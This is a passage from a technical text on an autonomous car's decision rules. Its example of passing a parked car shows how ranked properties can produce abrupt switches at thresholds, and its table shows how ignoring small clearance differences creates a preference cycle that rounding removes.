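Ranking can also introduce abrupt changes of behaviour. If not crossing the solid line ranks above making progress, the car passes a parked car that takes up 0.59 metres of the lane but stops for one that takes up 0.61. With a measurement error of 5 centimetres, it might start to pass and then stop halfway. The test for opposite demands in similar states finds these cases if the engineer treats the ranked choice in each state as the required action. As before, a buffer and a memory of the last choice help. For example, the car could finish a manoeuvre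 it has started unless a higher-ranked property requires it to stop.

Ignoring small differences can make the order inconsistent, for example if the car treats clearances that differ by less than 5 centimetres as equal and then prefers the shorter delay.

| Option | Missing clearance (centimetres) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 10 |

The car prefers B to A and C to B, because the clearances in each pair count as equal and the preferred option has the shorter delay. But it prefers A to C, because their clearances differ by 8 centimetres. Each option is worse than another, so the car has no best choice and might keep switching. Rounding each clearance down to a multiple of 5 centimetres before comparing avoids this cycle of preferences. A and B then both count as 0 and C as 5, so the car chooses B.
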